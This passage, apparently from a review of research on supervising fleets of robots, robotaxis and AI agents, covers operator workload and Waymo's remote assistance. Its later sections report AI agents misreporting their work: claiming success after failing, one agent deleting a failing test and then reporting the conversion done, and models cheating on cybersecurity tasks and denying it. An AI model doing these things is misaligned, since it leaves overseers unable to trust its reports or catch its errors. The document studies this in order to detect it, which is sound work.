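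Group commands made it easy to give orders, but the commander still had to find out what had happened to individual vehicles. Mass launches caused traffic jams, which *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) treats as one of the main obstacles to using the swarm efficiently. Commanders normally waited for stuck vehicles to free themselves. The commander's workload on the visitors' day was highest while establishing which vehicles were still stuck and whether the drones flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled, since drones returned to the launch area in both cases. The longest overload came during a similar effort to establish which vehicles were still active, which were disabled and which needed new batteries.

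Likewise, one instruction to an orchestrator can set ten agents to work, but it does nothing to establish which of the ten succeeded.

OFFSET also used a different standard of success from the fan-out studies, which require every machine to perform acceptably. A mission could go well even if many vehicles were stuck or disabled, because another vehicle could survey the same building. This standard suits some work with agents, such as having five of them look for the cause of the same bug when one correct answer is enough. It doesn't suit five agents that each change a different part of a program, since all five changes have to be right.

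Fleets of agents can also change size within minutes, and the person overseeing them may not feel the workload ease as soon as the fleet shrinks. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 34 people monitored simulated drone swarms that grew or shrank between episodes. Small changes had little effect on performance, but after a small reduction people still felt the workload of the larger swarm. This lingering effect was weaker after a large reduction.

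### Missed failures and false alarms

In the experiments described so far, the machines' reports were mostly accurate. Other experiments deliberately gave people automation that made mistakes. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had people fly a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and watching for faults in the drone's systems. One group watched for faults without help. A second had an automatic monitor that was always right. The other two groups had monitors that were right only 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to missing real faults. The researchers tracked where people looked.

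False alarms made people slower to check the system gauges after an alert. When the monitor missed faults, people could no longer assume that no alert meant no fault, so they went back to checking the gauges themselves, which left less time to search for targets and do their other tasks.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found the same division in performance. People handled system faults worse when an unreliable aid gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed faults. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is responding to an alert, from reliance, which is leaving things alone when there is no alert. The two were relatively independent in these experiments. A test that counted only the faults people caught would therefore overlook much of the harm from the aid's misses, which shows up in their other tasks.

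When an agent wrongly reports success, that corresponds to a missed fault, and when it asks for permission needlessly, that corresponds to a false alarm. If the finding carries over to agents, developers who get too many needless requests will respond to them more slowly or less carefully, and developers who have learned that reports of success can be wrong will go back to reading the work in full. That reading takes time from their other agents, and it usually takes longer than checking the simulator's gauges did.

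This prediction assumes that people discover the misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites evidence that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Their dependence can also vary with how obvious the aid's errors are. A fault in a simulated drone shows on the gauges, whereas a mistake in a program may surface weeks later or never. Developers might therefore keep trusting an agent that misses as often as the simulated monitor did. The experiments support the idea that people check more when they know about misses, but give much less reason to expect more checking when the misses stay hidden.

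Robots that report their own faults help their supervisors, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* by Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011), people directed a team of robots searching for victims after a disaster. One group had no alarms, another saw an alarm from every robot that detected a fault in itself, and a third saw only the most important alarm. No alarm indicated a victim, but people who saw all the alarms were faster to spot both failed robots and victims on camera, presumably because they spent less effort looking for failures. The groups didn't differ in the area they searched or the number of victims they found.

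According to the same paper, such alarms are hard to design for a team because an alarm needs a definition of what is abnormal. A robot can recognise some of its own faults, but it is difficult to say when the state of a whole team is abnormal. Chien and colleagues therefore used a search task in which the robots worked largely independently. The same difficulty arises with coding agents when two of them make changes that work separately but conflict, because neither agent has a fault of its own to report.

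In a later experiment, *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (2012), Chien, Lewis and colleagues had the computer show alarms one at a time, starting with the fault that was quickest to fix. On nearly every measure, people did as well as in the best of the other conditions, which showed either all alarms at once or the oldest first. Crandall and Cummings's team had found no benefit from automatic scheduling, but their system chose the robot for every interaction, including the planning of new tasks, while Chien's chose only among failed robots. Ordering known faults may be easier for a computer than deciding what a person should think about next.

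### Short missions with clear results

The experiments are good at isolating causes. Olsen and Wood could change the robots' speed without changing the maze or the controls, and Wickens and Dixon could compare two monitors that were wrong equally often but in opposite ways. The software also had access to the true state of every machine, as in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Findings about causes, such as that people check more after missed faults, are the most likely to apply to AI agents, and specific numbers, such as four to six robots, are much less likely to.

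| Study | People | Machines per person | Length | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 | 4 | 30 minutes | Drones carried out their missions on time |
| Olsen and Wood, each series of races | 8 | 18 available | Until the search was complete | A robot had touched every target |
| Crandall and Cummings | 12 | 2 to 8 | 8 minutes | Objects and robots were out of the maze |
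| Adams and colleagues | 2 | Over 100, some simulated | 1 to 3.5 hours | The team met its mission goals |

Half-hour simulator sessions are too short to show how people supervise late in a working day, and OFFSET suggests that fatigue is one thing they leave out. During the two-hour shift on the visitors' day, the commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 on a 100-point scale. The team's days at the site averaged 13.5 hours.

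The stakes were also low. Crandall and Cummings deducted one point for each robot lost in their maze and gave the best player a $100 gift certificate. People might watch more closely if a mistake could injure someone or delete a customer's data. They might also relax more after months without problems, which experiments this short can't test.

The biggest limitation of these four studies for work with agents is that none measured how long people take to decide whether a finished piece of work is right, or how often they get it wrong (see the last column of the table). A robot has either left the maze or not, and once it has, nobody needs to inspect the result. To measure checking time and accuracy, researchers need to give participants tasks containing flaws that the researchers already know about, and ask them to find the flaws.

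## What operating robotaxi fleets show

Robotaxi companies supervise fleets day and night, with passengers on board, and Waymo has published the most figures on how it does this. Waymo reported that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants supported 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. The 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions, the emergency services and towing.

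### How a request works

The car's software sends a request to a human assistant when it detects an ambiguous situation. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, it may send one even if the car could confidently carry on, because a person might add useful context. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and usually solves it before an assistant answers.

If advice arrives, the car compares it with what its sensors currently show. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant suggests a path that a cyclist is about to enter, and the car waits for the road to clear before taking it.

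If the car can't get help, it makes a safe stop on its own, typically at the side of the road. This is called a minimal risk condition. A Waymo looks for a place to pull over when it can't keep a stable connection to an assistant. It also pulls over after a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed the collision. If nobody can solve a Motional car's problem remotely, the car stays stopped and the company may send staff to it.

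Because a robotaxi can stop safely while it waits for help, an unanswered request delays the passenger but shouldn't cause a crash, so a company can accept an occasional wait. An AI agent can usually wait too, unless it has stopped halfway through a change that other people's work depends on.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that the companies assume a car can get off the road without guidance. Waymo and Tesla have prepared for cases in which it can't. Waymo has a tool, so far used only in training, that moves a stopped car at 2 miles per hour from a high-speed lane onto the shoulder. Tesla's staff can remotely drive a car out of a bad position instead of waiting for someone to reach it. Stopping also works less well when many cars do it at once and block the streets.

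### What 43 cars per person means

Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. Each assistant on duty covers 43 vehicles, which together drive about 340 of those miles. Suppose that each request takes one minute of an assistant's time and that assistants are busy 70% of the time, since several studies found that operators performed worse above that level. Each assistant can then answer 42 requests an hour, so assistants can handle at most about one request for every eight miles driven.

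Both assumptions are guesses, and one minute is probably too long, since Waymo says that an exchange typically lasts only seconds. Other guesses give very different results:

| Time per request | Share of time busy | Requests per assistant-hour | Miles between requests | Requests per ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70% | 42 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 20 seconds | 70% | 126 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 minute | 10% | 6 | 57 | 0.2 |

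The last column uses Waymo's average of about ten miles of driving per ride, which includes driving without a passenger. The same 70 people could be serving cars that send nearly four requests per ride or only one every five or six rides. The cars may also send many more requests than this, because requests that the cars resolve themselves take little of an assistant's time.

A commentary on the website Human Progress treats the ratio of 70 assistants to 3,000 cars as hard data that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most 70 cars can be getting help at any moment, so people help for only a small share of the time. But the ratio doesn't show how many situations call for help, because an exchange that lasts a few seconds barely adds to that share.

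The fleet of 3,000 includes cars that are parked or charging. If we also assume that a Waymo averages 16 miles per hour while driving, an average of about 1,500 are on the road at once, or 21 per assistant.

So the 43 to 1 ratio reflects rare or short requests, not how many cars a person can watch. Watching 43 video feeds to spot the car that was about to make a mistake would be a different job.

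The ratio also depends on the assistants sharing their work. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, about 70% of requests have to wait when a single assistant handles them all and is busy 70% of the time. If 70 equally busy assistants share all the requests, only about 0.3% wait. Waymo's pool gains less than the model predicts because not every assistant can take every type of request, but the advantage is still large.

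Sharing the work also makes breaks easy. A Waymo assistant who feels tired can log out, and the system passes her tasks to someone else. This works because anyone with the right training can interpret an unfamiliar street scene. A developer who runs her own agents usually can't hand off her work this way, since a colleague would first have to learn what each agent is working on and why.

### What the companies won't disclose

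Outsiders can't replace these guesses with facts without knowing how often the cars request help and how long staff take to answer. Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office. Waymo called the rate a trade secret. It also argued that the number of requests reveals little about how well the cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility, a smaller operator, replied that the companies' numbers aren't comparable and could mislead people.

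Those objections have some merit, but without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a high ratio of cars to staff means that the cars are capable or that the staff are overworked. Waymo says only that its requests per mile have fallen materially as the software has improved.

Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, compared with about 6% by March 2026. These are shares, so they don't show how much the total number of requests fell, but they do show that better software changes which questions reach people. If the easy questions disappear first, the average answer takes longer, and the number of vehicles one person can support grows more slowly than the drop in requests would suggest.

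Zoox tracks in real time how busy its assistants are, and if necessary it makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more assistants or transfers sessions to another centre. This protects the assistants from the kind of overload that people in the maze experiments caused themselves by using too many robots.

Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). With 70 assistants, that would be about 64 vehicles each, but Waymo said in February that it would adjust its staffing as demand changed, and no newer count appears to be public. Ratios can also reflect regulation rather than how many vehicles one person can supervise. The Human Progress commentary says Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

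### Cars that were wrong and didn't ask

A car can request help only if it detects that it has a problem. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. This is illegal while the bus is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars slowed or stopped for the buses as they should. But the software is also designed to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A new release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. As a result, the software could wrongly identify a car waiting for a bus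 as blocking it, and make the car drive on to get out of the way.

When a car's software has reached a wrong conclusion, it doesn't request help because it no longer detects any ambiguity. A measure of neglect time that relies on the car's own reports would therefore show the car performing well. According to a letter from Austin's school district quoted by Michigan Public (2025), one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

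Waymo reported that the fault had caused no collisions and finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented 23 of them by late January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* describes a further case on 25 March.

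In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

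Other faults followed the same pattern. One NHTSA recall notice describes software that could slow a car down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it. Another describes cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after incidents of this kind and gradually resumed them from late July. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo also recalled the fleet in November because cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand.

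Hiring more assistants wouldn't have prevented these errors if the cars never requested help. Waymo changed the software and restricted where and when the cars could drive. It tightened its weather limits after the flooding fault, and it took its driverless cars off freeways nationwide after California banned them from the state's freeways on 11 November. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when students ride the buses.

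The known errors are rare for the distance involved. Even at February's mileage, the fleet would have driven over 20 million miles during the weeks of those 11 incidents, though only part of that on freeways. Waymo also reports that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers. But a rate per mile understates how often the cars mishandle closed lanes and stopped school buses, because most miles include neither. The relevant rate for supervision is how often a car in one of these situations makes an error without asking for help, and Waymo's school bus recall report doesn't include it.

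### A good question with a wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin sent a remote assistant a question about a school bus and got the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the case. The bus was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

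It was a clear day, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined why the assistant got it wrong. Markey's office says signal delay may have given the assistant an outdated picture. The office also cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

Those assurances are more convincing for some kinds of advice than others. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But this car asked about the signals because its software was unsure of them, so it had little to check the answer against. It could have distrusted the answer and stayed where it was, but a car that always does so gains nothing by asking. An AI agent is in the same position if it asks a developer whether anyone still uses a database table and deletes it when she says no.

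The capacity formulas treat an interaction as complete once the person has responded, so by their measure a quick wrong answer is as efficient as a quick right one. To try to control for this, Waymo judges its assistants on correctness as well as speed, and an assistant who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain. But the company finds mistakes by reviewing samples of past events, which is too late to help the car involved.

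The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together (Koopman 2026, *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). The January case supports this view because the car stopped correctly on its own and drove on only after a person advised it.

### Who noticed the errors

According to School Transportation News, Austin's violations were discovered because the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, well before the software fault appeared. The cameras record vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out, and the recordings of Waymo vehicles went to the police. A district without cameras might have had as many violations and known about very few of them.

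Other errors were discovered in different ways. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. Waymo found what it calls the first known event, on 22 September 2025, by monitoring its cars in the field. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events.

Police officers witnessed some of the freeway incidents. Rivers reports that one Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to the account of a Bay Area couple who said a Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following it. Passengers can also report problems during a ride; in Tesla's robotaxis,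 for example, they can ask for help and talk to a remote operator.

Crashes are the hardest errors to miss because the cars detect collisions themselves and the companies have to report crashes to NHTSA. After a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

Most of this detection came too late to prevent the error, but it allowed Waymo to correct the whole fleet. Waymo finished the update eight weeks after the first known school bus event. Until then, any car with the faulty release could make the same mistake. Copies of one AI agent also share faults, so a developer can't assume that four agents will make independent mistakes.

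Waymo can rely on requests for help partly because its cars drive in public, around people who have cameras and good reason to complain. When a coding agent misreads a requirement, nobody may see it happen, though automated tests may catch the error or users may find it later.

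## What agents report when they fail

A robotaxi that has stopped in front of traffic cones asks for help while the remote assistant's answer can still change what it does. An AI agent's final report comes after the agent has acted, and indicates that nothing is left to do. If the agent wrongly reports success, the failed task drops off the supervisor's list along with the successful ones.

Cars also make errors without asking for help, as the school bus cases showed, and a car that wrongly passes a bus sends no message about it. An agent that gets its task wrong, however, may confidently report that it succeeded, which gives the supervisor a reason not to check.

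### Nearly ten thousand customer-service tasks

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents do this. Advani collected 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each run, the agent can look up and change records, for example to cancel a flight or issue a refund. A program then compares the final state of the system with the correct one, so the verdict doesn't depend on what the agent wrote.

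The agents completed 8,146 of the tasks and failed 1,730. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 of them the agent claimed to have done something, such as processing a refund, that hadn't happened. Another 753 were honest failures, in which the agent said it couldn't do the task, handed the customer to a person, or ended by asking whether to proceed. The remaining 361 messages contained both kinds of wording or neither. Advani had 200 of the failures labelled by hand, and 91.5% of those labels matched the automatic ones.

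| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | False share of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 7% |

A supervisor needs the last column because she has a list of runs that seem to have worked and wants to know how many of them failed. The 8,146 real successes and 616 false ones add up to 8,762 apparent successes, 7% of which are false. If the ambiguous failures also look like successes to her, the share is 11%.

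The hypothetical developer described earlier ran 11 agents, read none of their work and received 15 results an hour. If 7% of her apparent successes were false, she would accept about one false result an hour.

The telecom tasks are the exception. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records, but in telecom the simulated customer could independently check whether the problem was solved. A robotaxi's passenger can check the result in the same way. Advani hypothesizes that the customer's ability to check explains the exception, but does not claim more because there was only one such set of tasks, with 15 false successes, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

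False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Anthropic models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so two agents that fail equally often can need very different amounts of checking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in its false successes that reasoning mostly consisted of arguments that the action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

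Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, a test in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and record their own verdict. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, 75.8% were marked "success". The figure is now dated, since it comes from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. It also covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two recorded success whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. The verdicts came from a database field, so these false successes aren't a product of sorting messages by their wording.

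### Why other models miss it

A supervisor with too many reports to check might ask a second language model to read each run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and several phrasings of the question.

The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. No judge scored above 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Even giving the judges a full specification of the task, which the agents hadn't received, didn't help.

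The judges were responding to how the agents described their work. Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. The judges found the honest failure more suspicious roughly 70% to 82% of the time, although both kinds of run had failed and a judge of outcomes should find them about equally suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score for telling false successes from real ones, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

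A much simpler classifier did better, scoring 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It counts the words and pairs of words in a run, and learns from runs with known outcomes which ones go with false success. It learned what false successes looked like in these particular tasks, whereas the judges relied on a general idea of what finished work sounds like. Advani had also used wording to label the failures, but hiding the 30 most telling words from the classifier made almost no difference, which suggests it hadn't simply rediscovered the labelling rule.

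The scores on AppWorld, 0.54 for the best judge and 0.95 for the classifier, are harder to interpret because that data set contains only failed runs. A judge that correctly marked all of them as failures would score about 0.5, so 0.54 doesn't show that the judges were bad at the task.

The classifier caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of the runs for a person to read. At that rate, a supervisor with 1,000 apparent successes, 70 of them false, would find about 50 of the false ones by reading the 100 flagged runs. About 20 would remain among the 900 she hadn't read, or about 2%.

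Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but the judge's test made a high catch rate harder to reach. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the runs in the judge's test and 7% in the classifier's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all runs can catch only about 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores, which don't depend on this proportion, are still higher for the classifier.

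The classifier does worse on kinds of task it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.70 or below. It recovered most of the loss with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area, but someone has to find out what really happened in each run to label it. A developer whose tasks change every week may never have enough examples. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier that could only read the record of a run. A newer model that can also query the database may do better.

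### Reports about software

Most programming tasks have no database that shows the right final state, so *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) compares an agent's report with the record of its actions. Twelve agents had to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. About 55% of all the reports were therefore misleading.

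Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read them all. Requiring an agent to delegate to helper agents increased the number of files read, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete still came with a misleading report. The delegating agent can therefore pass on a false success to a developer who sees only its combined summary.

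Severe cases are much rarer in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted one that was failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. Much of the difference between 2% and 55% comes from what each study counted. Tosato counted any gap the agent didn't mention, in tasks designed to reveal such gaps, while the Transluce study counted only severe cases in people's ordinary work.

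False reports take time to deal with even when users discover them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined real conversations in which the agent later admitted that its report had been wrong. Overstated success was the most common type. Dealing with such a report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and running time. These averages exclude false reports that nobody discovered.

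Asking an agent whether it did the work is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Measuring before reporting

Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, found a way to make such reports much more accurate. They studied agents that write code to design mechanical parts, because software can measure the finished parts exactly. The study used 13 tasks, such as designing a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and 122 automatic checks of sizes, positions and volumes. Under each arrangement, four models attempted each task three times, for a total of 156 attempts.

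In the simplest arrangement, the agent wrote its code once and reported. It claimed to be done in 153 of the 156 attempts, and 64% of those claims were right. In 33 of the wrong claims, the code hadn't produced a valid part, which anyone who opened the file would notice. The other 22 (14.1% of all attempts) were silent failures, in which the part looked sound but failed at least one check.

In another arrangement, the agent received measurements of its part and could revise the code, but it couldn't report that it was done until it had seen the final version's measurements. Nobody told it whether the part had passed. Silent failures fell from 22 to 5, or 3.2% of attempts, and 96% of the agent's claims to be finished were right. In 30 attempts it made no such claim. For a supervisor, the rule turned many false reports into visible exceptions or correct parts.

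The rule about reporting mattered as well as the measurements. When the researchers supplied the same measurements but let the agent report before seeing those for its final version, there were 14 silent failures, compared with 5 under the rule, and 68% of the claims were right, compared with 96%. The difference in silent failures could just about be chance, and two of the four models ran months apart in the two conditions. The difference in correct claims is too large to attribute to chance.

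Agents that reported measurements didn't always draw honest conclusions from them. One agent designed a sleeve whose central hole stopped halfway through. It noted in its final reply that the hole was half the required length, but still ended the reply with "DONE".

Rodrigues and colleagues also tried a separate checker, the same model in a different role. It limited silent failures to 4, but the agents claimed to be finished in only 57% of attempts and didn't solve more tasks than in the simplest arrangement. The checker also held back 11 correct parts, so a person supervising that system would spend part of her time on unnecessary exceptions.

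The study is small, and 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three main arrangements came from one L-shaped bracket with an ambiguous specification. The gap remains without the bracket, with a silent failure rate of 11.1% for single attempts and 1.4% with compulsory measurement.

### Why agents report success

The design study and the telecom tasks suggest that agents misreport partly because they have no independent way to check whether they succeeded. A car has cameras and collision sensors, but an agent usually learns the results of its work only from its tools' replies. A reply showing that a command ran can look much like one showing that the command achieved something.

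Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, describes a feature on a personal website that notified search engines of changed pages and reported how many it had submitted. The search service was rejecting every submission, but the feature counted attempts and presented them as results. Leth, an engineer who works with Claude Code, discovered this by accident and later found that three features with the same kind of fault had shipped in one quarter. Finished software can therefore keep reporting false success after the agent's session ends.

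Training may make the problem worse. Developers train agents by rewarding runs that score well, and the score can depend partly on what the agent claims. If a language model scores the runs and favours confident wording, as Advani's judges did, an agent that claims success will score higher than one that admits failure. This is an inference, since Advani didn't train any agents on the judges' scores. But accidental rewards do shape behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training exercises that unintentionally rewarded the model for guessing login details. The behaviour spread to other exercises, and Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

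Vague goals cause another kind of false success. A robotaxi's goal is an address, but a request to design a bracket or fix an unreliable test leaves more open to interpretation. In the design study, an engineer graded 81 of the parts without seeing the automatic verdicts and disagreed with 14 of those verdicts, 10 of them on the ambiguous bracket. If two competent graders can't agree on whether a part meets its specification, an agent may truthfully report success as it understood the task and still deliver the wrong thing. Measuring the result helps only after someone has decided what it should be.

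Tests have the same limit, because they check only what somebody thought to include. On another of Leth's projects, a new safety check made one operation 22 times slower. Nearly all the tests checked only whether results were correct, so they passed. The problem surfaced because one test happened to have a time limit.

### Are newer models more honest?

Agents do stop and ask. In Advani's data, agents that failed reported the failure more often than they claimed success, and GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in only 13% of its failures. Those models date from around the beginning of 2026, and there is evidence that later ones report more honestly.

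According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier Claude models. The card's key findings don't give a rate. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Claude Fable 5. In a test of how honestly models summarise their coding work, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. This is a very large improvement, but a rate as high as 65% suggests that the test uses situations that invite dishonesty, so 4.6% is probably not how often Fable 5 misreports ordinary work. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

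More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to misreport. In the design study's single attempts, 31% to 37% of the valid parts that the two weaker models reported as finished were wrong, compared with 8% to 10% for the two stronger models. When measurement was compulsory, the rate across all four models was 4%.

However, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to say something false when it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic also reports that its main automated audit has relatively little coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, which is when developers rely most on agents' reports. It also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

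A lower rate of false successes doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them, because a developer who trusts her agents more may run more of them. If the false share of apparent successes drops from 7% to 2% while their number rises from 15 to 60 an hour, she accepts slightly more false ones. She also has less reason to read any particular report, since at 2% she would read 50 on average to find one false success. The simulator studies suggest that people check less when they rarely see an aid miss something.

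### When nothing raises an exception

A supervisor who managed by exception would have dealt with the 753 honest failures in Advani's study, or 44% of all failures. Checking every ambiguous ending as well would have raised that share to 64%. To catch the other 616 failures, she would have needed a signal other than the agent's report, such as a customer's complaint or a check of the database.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in spring 2026 in which something went wrong in a personal-assistant system while every automatic indicator showed that all was well. Wu runs the system, which has about 40 scheduled jobs, collects information and sends digests by messaging app. It had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

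In one incident, a badly encoded character cut a request short and produced an error message. A logging mistake then put the error text where the next step expected research notes. The language model at that step had to look for themes in the notes, and it wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest. Every component did what it was built to do. The fluent article gave no hint of an error, whereas a crash would have stopped the job and a blank digest would have looked odd.

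Only a few of the 22 incidents involved invented text like this. Many were ordinary software faults, such as a job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. No usable warning reached a person in any of the incidents. People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and finding it strange, or by noticing that it was missing. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone found them.

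Wu counted only silent failures, so the 70% figure does not describe how people discover failures in general. The figure also comes from one system, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents themselves. Even so, the user was an expert who knew what the digests should look like. A developer with ten agents working on unfamiliar parts of a program is less likely to notice that something is odd.

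In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup. It also blocked the diagnostic tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. In another case, 67 of the automatic checks had been running empty for months, so they passed every time. A supervisor who waits for exceptions can't tell an empty check from one that has found nothing wrong. Wu discovered the empty checks by deliberately introducing a fault and seeing that no alarm went off.

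## What experiments with people running several agents found

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested whether a better display lets one developer run more agents. They recruited 16 developers from their own company, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer spent 20 minutes on a small dating app and 20 minutes on a small shopping app, using ParallelPilot, the researchers' supervision dashboard, for only one of them. Without the dashboard, they could still open several sessions of the coding agent GitHub Copilot, make separate copies of the project and keep notes.

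Each app came with six tickets, which are short written requests for changes. Two required changes to the same file, and another two required changes that had to be compatible with each other, so developers who launched six agents at once risked conflicts. Half of the developers used ParallelPilot first, and the researchers also balanced which app developers used with it.

| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
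|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the agents' output (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.69 |

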